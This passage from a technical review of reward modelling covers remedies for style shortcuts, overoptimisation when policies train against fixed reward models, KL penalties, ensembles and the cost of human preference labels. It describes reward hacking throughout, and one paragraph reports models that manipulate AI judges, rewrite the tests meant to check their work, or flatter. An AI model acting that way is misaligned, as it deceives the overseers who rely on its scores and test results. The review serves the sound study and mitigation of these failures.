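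Hong and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. For each small batch of comparisons used in training, they average the scores of all the responses, preferred and rejected, square the average, and add a small multiple of the result to the loss. They present the penalty as a way to limit extreme scores. It discourages drift in the general level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain, but it doesn't act directly on margins, since a pair with scores of +10 and −10 averages zero and adds nothing to the penalty. They did measure less spread in the internal representations, so the penalty has an effect, but their explanation of it seems incomplete.

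*DynaCF* (dynamic counterfactual sensitivity; Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) directly targets shortcuts. It uses simple rules to rewrite each preferred response, keeping the content but making the formatting, tone and phrasing more neutral. During training, it measures how much the margin changes when the rewritten response replaces the original. The pair's weight in the loss is one minus that change, with a further deduction if the preference flips and a minimum of 0.1. For example, if the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair's weight is 0.6.

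Data augmentation, a more familiar use of rewritten responses, adds them to the training data as extra comparisons, on the assumption that the original label still applies. DynaCF uses them only to measure how much the model relies on style, so a rewrite that accidentally spoils a good answer doesn't add a wrong label to the training data.

RewardBench 2 is a doubtful test of such remedies. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that length, formatting and refusal wording correlate with its labels, so a reward model could score higher by using them, although they did not test whether any does. RM-Bench is more informative because it varies style on purpose. The wrong answer is presented more elaborately in its hard pairs, and the right answer is in its easy pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ordinary training and with each remedy, using the strongest penalty that Hong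 and colleagues tried.

| Remedy and reward model | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-zero, Llama 3.1 8B (Hong and colleagues) | 47.8 → 55.7 | 88.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 70.0 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3 4B (Liu and colleagues) | 41.3 → 50.0 | 91.3 → 91.1 | 69.0 → 73.1 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3 8B (Liu and colleagues) | 49.8 → 54.4 | 90.3 → 90.4 | 72.2 → 74.2 |

With ordinary training, none of the three models beat chance (50%) on the hard pairs. The sum-to-zero penalty raised the score on those pairs by about 8 points but lowered it on the easy pairs by 6.5, so the overall score did not change. One would expect this if the model relied less on style but had not become better at detecting errors. DynaCF looks better because it improved the score on the hard pairs with almost no loss on the easy ones, though it only brought the smaller model up to chance on the hard pairs.

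DynaCF also has to keep updating its weights during training, because the shortcuts a model will rely on can't be detected before it has learned any preferences. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the 4B model's overall score was 66.4, below the 69.0 from ordinary training. They evaluated their reward models only on benchmarks, so it isn't known whether DynaCF leads to better policies.

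Hong and colleagues found some evidence of this kind for the sum-to-zero penalty. They trained one small Qwen policy on a reward model with a milder version of the penalty and another on an ordinary reward model. The first policy's answers were about 40% shorter. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for the advantage of length, its win rate was 9.0%, against 8.4% for the second. That difference is too small to mean much, but the shorter answers were apparently no worse.

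### Should close pairs count for more?

To correct the problem they identified, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's weight in the loss by the distance between its two representations, so that closer pairs count for more. In tests on reward models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench by more than 5%. The method fits Verhoeven and colleagues' view that reward models should memorise difficult comparisons instead of easy ones.

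Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, got good results by doing nearly the opposite. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, discarded the comparisons where its scores for the two responses differed least, and trained a new reward model on the rest. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. For Llama 2 7B, the policy's win rate was 90% with the filtered data and 80% with all of it. For Mistral 7B, it was 75% and 64%, and for a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, 70% and 65%. The new reward models were about as accurate on held-out comparisons as the old one, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

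Some of the gain may be luck. The win rates are the best from several cut-offs, which kept between 40% and 60% of the data. With Mistral, a random 60% of the data also beat the full dataset, by more than 4 points.

Label noise probably explains the conflict. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the comparisons again. It agreed with the original label less than half the time among the fifth of pairs with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time among the fifth with the largest. In a dataset like this, the two responses in a close pair are often about equally good, so a model that learns which one won has memorised a nearly random choice. Xie and colleagues' argument is about carefully curated data, where a close pair is more likely to contain one decisive mistake. Giving close pairs extra weight is therefore reasonable when somebody has checked the labels, but risky when each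 label is one person's quick judgement.

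## What happens when a policy is trained against a fixed reward model?

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy trains against its scores, because training makes responses with undeservedly high scores more common. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents on nine Atari games while updating the reward model with fresh comparisons. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

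None of the new agents did significantly better, even though they had a finished reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. As training continued in these games, the reward predicted by the frozen model kept rising while the real game score collapsed. The agents had found ways of playing that earned a high predicted reward but few points.

Careless labelling is an unlikely explanation, since most of the labels came from a program that could see the real game score. When an agent found a loophole in the original runs, new labels could soon mark down the behaviour, and Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the game score. With a frozen reward model, nothing corrected the mistake. The other six games showed no comparable collapse, though, and the published training curves cover only one run for each of the three that did.

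Researchers usually describe this as a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Lambert's *Over Optimization* quotes both Goodhart's wording and the better-known paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score may measure quality well among the responses that people compared, but much less well among responses that a policy has learned to write to raise that score.

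The same thing happens with language models and human labels. In an experiment described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to check its progress. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This test may understate the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, so the second may have shared some of the first one's errors.

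### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes far more judgements than anyone would pay people to make, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

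The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold curves well. Both give the gold reward, relative to that of the starting policy, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from that policy.

Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is usually also written β.) Both coefficients must be fitted separately for each method. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

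Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Training against larger proxies produced higher gold reward. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, so the improvement came from a smaller β. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though less predictably. Increasing the policy's size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

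### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, the gold reward is αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β

Putting this into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. The curve returns to zero, the level of the starting policy, at twice the peak's distance.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. The table converts distances into numbers of samples using the best-of-n formula for KL divergence.

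| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

With these coefficients, choosing the best of 22,000 responses is about as good as choosing the best of six. A developer who stopped at 16 samples would get 90% of the possible gain and see no decline. Best-of-n is fairly hard to over-optimize because the distance grows slowly with the number of samples.

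For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so gold reward peaks at log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 (d² = 7.4 nats), where gold reward is 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

A policy can also go past the peak much faster in reinforcement learning, since each update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. On that plot, the gold reward rose more slowly at first with reinforcement learning but reached a higher peak.

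One of the paper's examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows details lost in the averages. With 10 samples, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge".

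The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment is an imperfect imitation of human preferences, so the experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another. They acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The general shape of the curves is probably informative about real RLHF, but there is no reason to expect the peak to be in the same place when the labels come from people.

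### Why noise alone is not enough

Part of the problem comes from selecting for high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it, and the top scorer among many responses usually scores highly for both reasons.

Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, that the error is independent of the gold reward, and that both follow a normal distribution. Then, on average,

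gain in gold reward = gain in proxy reward × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the gold reward and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better. The other point is error. If the error has three times the variance of the gold reward, the real gain is half a point.

The fraction stays above zero however large the error is, so more optimisation would always increase the gold reward, only more slowly. Noise of this kind can explain why the gold reward lags behind the proxy, but not why it falls.

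The same assumptions help explain why both rewards initially rise roughly in proportion to d. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 × KL), or about 1.4σd. Normally distributed noise lowers the slope of this line, multiplying it by the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards. The line stays straight, so this noise can reduce α but cannot produce the downward bend that β describes.

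Rare but enormous errors would have a different effect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that produced such responses 1% of the time would gain 10 points of proxy reward on average. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.08 nats, because it would behave as before the other 99% of the time, and its gold reward would hardly change. If errors were normally distributed, a one-in-a-million error would be only about five standard deviations above average, so the same shift would gain about 0.05 standard deviations.

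Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet are no better than it. They also proved that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the gold reward grow without limit.

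They then examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate, and found little to exploit. A policy that used the best such text 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. Heavy tails therefore seem an unlikely cause of the declines researchers have measured. However, two models are a small sample, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

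### Leaving the region that the data covers

The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent of quality. Suppose the summaries in a dataset are 20 to 50 words long, and the longer one usually wins because it leaves out less. A reward model can fit these comparisons by giving a slightly higher score for each extra word. Readers would find a 200-word summary tedious, but the dataset has no summaries that long. The policy keeps adding words because the score keeps rising, even after each extra word starts to make the summary worse.

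Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind cause most of the decline in gold reward. They interpret a smaller β as a sign of a more robust reward model, which is consistent with β falling as their proxies grew.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that accuracy on held-out comparisons does little to predict such failures. They pretrained a language model five times and trained five reward models from each copy, changing only the random seeds. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be equally good. But the reward models also agreed less and less about the policy's summaries as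 reinforcement learning went on. The training comparisons had determined how to score typical summaries but not the unusual ones that the policy learned to write.

In these explanations, the policy finds the reward model's errors by trial and error. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. That is a serious limitation in 2026. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent cases, including models that manipulate an AI judge or rewrite the tests meant to check their work, as well as more familiar problems such as verbosity and flattery. Curves measured on models with at most 6 billion parameters are weak evidence about how far one can safely optimise a much more capable policy.

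### What does the KL penalty protect against?

The usual defence is to subtract from the reward a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty just made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, much as stopping training early would have done. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

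Stopping training at the right moment is valuable, but that moment is hard to identify because the proxy reward keeps rising after the quality of the policy's outputs has peaked. A developer needs some other measurement, such as new human comparisons, to choose the strength of the penalty.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues derived an exact expression for the gold reward lost by using a proxy. It assumes that training finds the ideal policy for a given penalty coefficient. That policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the reward model's scores, and therefore on any errors in them. If two equally good responses start out equally likely and the reward model overrates one by half a point, that response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with a coefficient of 0.5, and 148 times as likely with a coefficient of 0.1.

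The inflated scores of an overfitted reward model are harmful because they weaken the penalty relative to the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the penalty coefficient, so a penalty that worked well with one reward model may be too weak for another that ranks responses identically but has larger margins.

Despite the exponential, a reward model's errors don't always do harm. If they are independent of quality for every prompt, the expression gives a loss of zero. The ideal policy then has the same average gold reward as one trained on a perfect reward model with the same penalty, though it has moved further from the starting model. Errors do damage when they are related to quality, for instance when the answers the reward model overrates most are long ones that readers dislike.

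Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the highest reward any method could achieve at each KL divergence, and compared it with results on summarisation and on avoiding harmful answers. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, DPO and a newer reinforcement learning method called GRPO fell well short. The study measured the reward being optimised, not the gold reward, but its results support the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same gain. Limiting KL divergence is therefore a crude safeguard, because much of the policy movement it restricts has little to do with the reward. Best-of-n is hard to use as a substitute because it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to approach the limit at high KL divergence.

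### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, then when one scores a response too high, the others probably will not.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to combine the scores from several reward models. The simplest takes the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so a response loses points when the models score it differently.

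Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all five give response B 1.2. The fifth model's score for A is probably a mistake. A's average is 1.4, so averaging still ranks it above B. Worst-case scoring gives A 0.9 and B 1.2. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives A about 1.08 and leaves B at 1.2. Both pessimistic methods therefore rank B above A.

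This only works if the models' scores are comparable. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so one model might score every response to a prompt 2 points lower than the other models do. The lowest score would then always come from that model, and the ensemble would behave like a single reward model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

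Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. The proxies in each ensemble shared the same pretrained starting point and training data, and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, gold reward did not decline with the two pessimistic methods, with or without the reversed labels. Averaging avoided a decline only when the labels were clean. The ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. These improvements were measured with proxies of 44 million parameters, tiny by current standards, but the pessimistic methods also helped with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy.

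The decline in gold reward was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, pessimistic scoring reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the decline and barely lowered gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced the final gold reward. An ensemble can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point before gold reward starts to fall.

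### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues came to a less optimistic conclusion. They used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and tested two kinds of ensemble. In a finetune ensemble, the five reward models come from one pretrained model. In a pretrain ensemble, each model comes from a separate pretraining run, which takes far more compute but makes the models more varied.

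The more varied ensembles, the pretrain ensembles, worked better. When the best of several summaries was picked by average score, it beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time with pretrain ensembles, 87.3% with finetune ensembles and 85.3% with single reward models. These win rates are based on scores from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Combining scores pessimistically mattered less than in the other study. Differences between ways of combining scores were generally small, averaging was usually at or near the top, and taking the lowest score was worse overall.

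In reinforcement learning, single reward models often lowered measured quality, as did many finetune ensembles. Pretrain ensembles did so only with the smallest reward models. However, the judge for these results had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, showed more overoptimisation. An evaluator that shares training data with the reward model can miss the same errors.

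Some failures affected every reward model in an ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In summarisation, the length of the policy's outputs and the amount of text copied from the original post both doubled, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and vague, with fewer numbers that could be wrong.

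No way of combining the scores would have helped much here, because the models gave similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles reveal uncertainty about close calls but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. These are the responses that reinforcement learning is most likely to produce.

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors limit the benefit. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of c, the error of an average over k models has a variance of

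c + (1 − c)/k

If reward models have equal error variance and independent errors, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 0.6 times, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5 times.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a similar result for the policy. As an ensemble grows, the gold reward of the ideal policy trained on the average score approaches the value it would have if the reward model had only the errors that all the models share. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. If the models share no errors, the policy ends up as good as one trained on the gold reward. If they do share errors, adding more models doesn't remove them.

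The two experimental papers may disagree partly because they used different labels. A related language model may find it easier to imitate a gold model's preferences than people's preferences, which would leave fewer shared errors. The training procedures also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, which moved the policies far from their starting point when the penalty was weak. Their results are probably a better guide to intensive training on human comparisons, though neither paper had people judge the final policies in its main tests.

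### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times as much computing per score as a single model. Weight averaging avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models and then averaging their corresponding weights to make one network, which needs no more computing to run than one of the originals. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024, under the name WARM.

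Averaging the weights of several reward models into one network takes less computation than running them all, but it limits how varied the models can be. It generally works only for networks that started from the same pretrained model, because a given weight can play completely different roles in two networks that were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has therefore looked only at models with the same pretraining, which formed the less effective kind of ensemble in their experiments. The averaged network also returns only one score, so developers can no longer see when the original models disagree and lower a response's score when they do.

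## What do comparisons cost, and how much does each further one buy?

More comparisons generally make a reward model more accurate and harder to exploit, but developers have to pay people to read and compare the responses. Lambert estimates that as of 2026 a single human preference label costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At those prices, the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues generated with a gold model would have cost at least $100,000 if people had made them.

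### What sets the price

Longer responses cost more to compare because they take longer to read. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on replacing human labels with AI ones, estimates that a comparison with 304 words to read costs $0.67, based on Google Cloud's average price for human labelling of about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labellers and the higher rates that experts charge. Video clips can be much cheaper to judge than text. The contractors who compared Christiano and colleagues' robot clips averaged at most about five seconds per comparison, which would cost four cents at $30 an hour.

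Pay varies even more than length. *Feeding the machine*, a feature about the data industry, reports pay of around $30 an hour on the labelling platform of Surge AI, which supplies human data to AI laboratories. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for physicists and up to $400 for a civil rights attorney. Surge has offered startup chief executives and venture capital partners as much as $1,000 an hour, according to *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg story.

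The table shows what one comparison costs in wages if the labeller reads 240 words a minute and decides immediately.

| Pay per hour | 304 words to read | 3,000 words to read |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0.63 | $6.25 |
| $120 | $2.53 | $25 |
| $400 | $8.44 | $83 |

Checking a legal citation or running a program can take much longer than reading, so the true figures for experts are probably higher. The laboratory also pays the company that finds the labellers. Contractors at Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, reportedly receive 60–70% of the amount billed (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*). At that rate, the $83 comparison would cost the laboratory about $120 to $140.

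Developers often pay several people to label the same pair, because single labels are unreliable. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of ¥6.3, a little under a dollar, for a pair labelled by three people. It reports about ¥150 for a prompt with nine responses, which form 36 pairs. That is less than the ¥227 that 36 pairs would cost at ¥6.3 each.

Ranking the nine responses, as some of the InstructGPT labellers did, is cheaper than judging the 36 pairs separately, because the labeller doesn't have to reread each response for each of its eight pairs. But a ranking also contains less information. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices could carry up to 36. Two datasets with the same number of comparisons can therefore differ a lot in both cost and information.

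### What laboratories spend

Each major AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data, according to a *Time* investigation cited in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025). Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of this came from makers of foundation models, according to *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein).

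None of these figures separates comparisons from other work. Lambert says the other main uses of human data today are writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do, and much of the expert pay probably goes to those. The best public figure for comparisons alone is old. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference labels for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. At $1 to $10 each, that would buy between 800,000 and 8 million comparisons.

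### Contracts and delays

The price per label understates the cost, because developers throw some of the labels away. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with a data vendor, which costs about $500,000 and is small by industry standards. The developer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in unusual cases. The vendor then delivers a batch of comparisons each week. The developer discards more of the data from the early batches, which serve partly to show where labellers have misunderstood the instructions. The developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

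If the six batches are the same size and the developer discards the first two, the developer has paid $500,000 for only four usable batches, and each usable comparison has cost 50% more than its nominal price.

Poor timing also wastes money. Developers have to book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and vendors plan their workforces so tightly that a customer can't always postpone. A team whose training pipeline isn't ready may therefore have to keep paying for comparisons between responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a final model.

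Small teams are at a further disadvantage because vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Lambert also reports that vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Many new teams avoid human labels and rely on public reward models or on AI labels, which cost less than a cent each.

### Is there a minimum useful amount?

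Gao and colleagues trained reward models of many sizes on different numbers of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising a policy against them raised the gold reward only slightly. Above 2,000, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones usually improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. The researchers warn that this last finding contradicts some of their other internal results and may be a quirk of the set-up.

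A model trained on less data also receives fewer updates, so the small datasets might have failed only because training was too short. Gao and colleagues tested this by giving a reward model four times as many updates in two ways. Four passes over the same comparisons produced no more gold reward than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. The improvement therefore came from the new comparisons rather than the extra updates. With human labels, extra passes can do harm, as they did in Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments.

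The threshold of 2,000 is not a general rule. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, presumably because it is easier to learn to recognize a good backflip than a good answer to any request. Gao and colleagues' reward models started from GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters. A newer language model may already represent much of what distinguishes a good answer, and so need fewer comparisons to start learning.

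### Two limits on the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking the number of comparisons to gold reward. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They argue that the largest gain in gold reward that a developer can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K determines the gain. If K is smaller, more comparisons don't help unless the policy may also move further. If log M is smaller, moving further doesn't help without more comparisons.

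The formula comes from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of all responses is suitable. The starting policy picks among the suitable responses independently of their rewards, so its reward is average. The trained policy can use the labels to choose better responses.

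Even with a perfect reward model, a KL divergence of K nats from the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of reward under that policy. Best-of-n sampling roughly reaches this limit when n is large, because the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average and selecting it uses about log n nats.

The limit from M arises because M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses. In the simplified model, labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one from outside the dataset gives an average reward. The policy can do no better than the best suitable response in the dataset, and on average at most 2pM are suitable. A larger dataset improves that best response only slowly, because exceptional responses are rare. The best of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and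 the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above.

Together, these arguments give an upper bound:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound holds however cleverly the reward model learns from the labels, and whether or not the labels are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come fairly close to this bound by selecting √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. With 10,000 comparisons, this ranks 141 responses. If the labels are noisy, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the errors average out as the number of responses grows. The logarithm of 141 is about half the logarithm of 20,000, the largest number of responses that 10,000 comparisons could include. The gain depends on the square root of this logarithm, so the method guarantees about 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper bound when data are the limiting factor and both the dataset and the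 KL budget are large.

The result also suggests how far to let a policy move. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising K in line with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, K can therefore rise by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means drawing ten times as many samples. The actual value of K is harder to set because it depends on p, which the experiments don't estimate. For 100,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11.5 nats if every response suits every prompt, but 4.6 nats if one in a thousand does.

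### Testing the formula

To test how the gain grows with M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from a small Qwen3 model. They paired up the responses, using each only once, and the gold model labelled the resulting 300,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

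For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They repeated this with an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to high-scoring responses in a large sample instead of training a policy. In some experiments, they also added noise to the labels, so that about a third differed from the gold model's ranking.

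They then fitted four curves to the results. The table shows how much of the variation each curve explained in three of the best-of-n experiments (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Gain grows with | 0.6B, clean labels | 0.6B, noisy labels | 1.7B, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.511 |

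The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. With clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but the difference was negligible for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the gain by 25% if it were exactly proportional to log M, and by about 12% if it were proportional to √log M.

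The lower end of the curves needs careful interpretation because the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Each training update used 600 comparisons, so the reward model trained on the smallest dataset received one update, while the one trained on all the data received 500. The curves therefore partly reflect prompt variety and training length. A developer who collects one or two comparisons per prompt would cover far more prompts for the same money, and might see a different curve.

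The theory also doesn't fully explain why the formula fits. It assumes that labels carry no information about responses outside the dataset, but the experiment tested the proxies only on new responses to new prompts, where they could succeed only by generalising. One could interpret each "response" in the theory as a type of response, such as a polite refusal or a worked solution, which can recur across prompts. This analogy is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it.

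Human labels could also behave differently. The gold model applies the same standard to every pair, and the noise the researchers added is random, so it averages out with enough data. People share some mistakes, such as preferring a confident wrong answer, and more labels from them make the reward model better at reproducing those mistakes. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing human preferences next, along with policies that are actually trained.

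Their results also cover only comparisons chosen in advance. If developers could choose each comparison after seeing earlier labels, and the labels were free of noise, a knockout tournament would find the best of 10,001 responses with 10,000 comparisons. Comparing all pairs would find the best of only 141 with the same number. If rewards were normally distributed, the tournament's winner would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the all-pairs winner about 2.6. This example exaggerates the advantage, because real labels are noisy and developers need good answers to many prompts, but it shows that the formula need not hold when developers choose comparisons as they go.

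### What ten times the budget buys

The table covers the case where data are the limit, and assumes that the gain is exactly proportional to √log M. Its price of $1.30 per comparison is towards the low end of Lambert's range.

| Comparisons | √log M | Gain relative to 10,000 comparisons | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.87 | $1,300 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 1.00 | $13,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 1.12 | $130,000 |
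| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 1.22 | $1.3 million |

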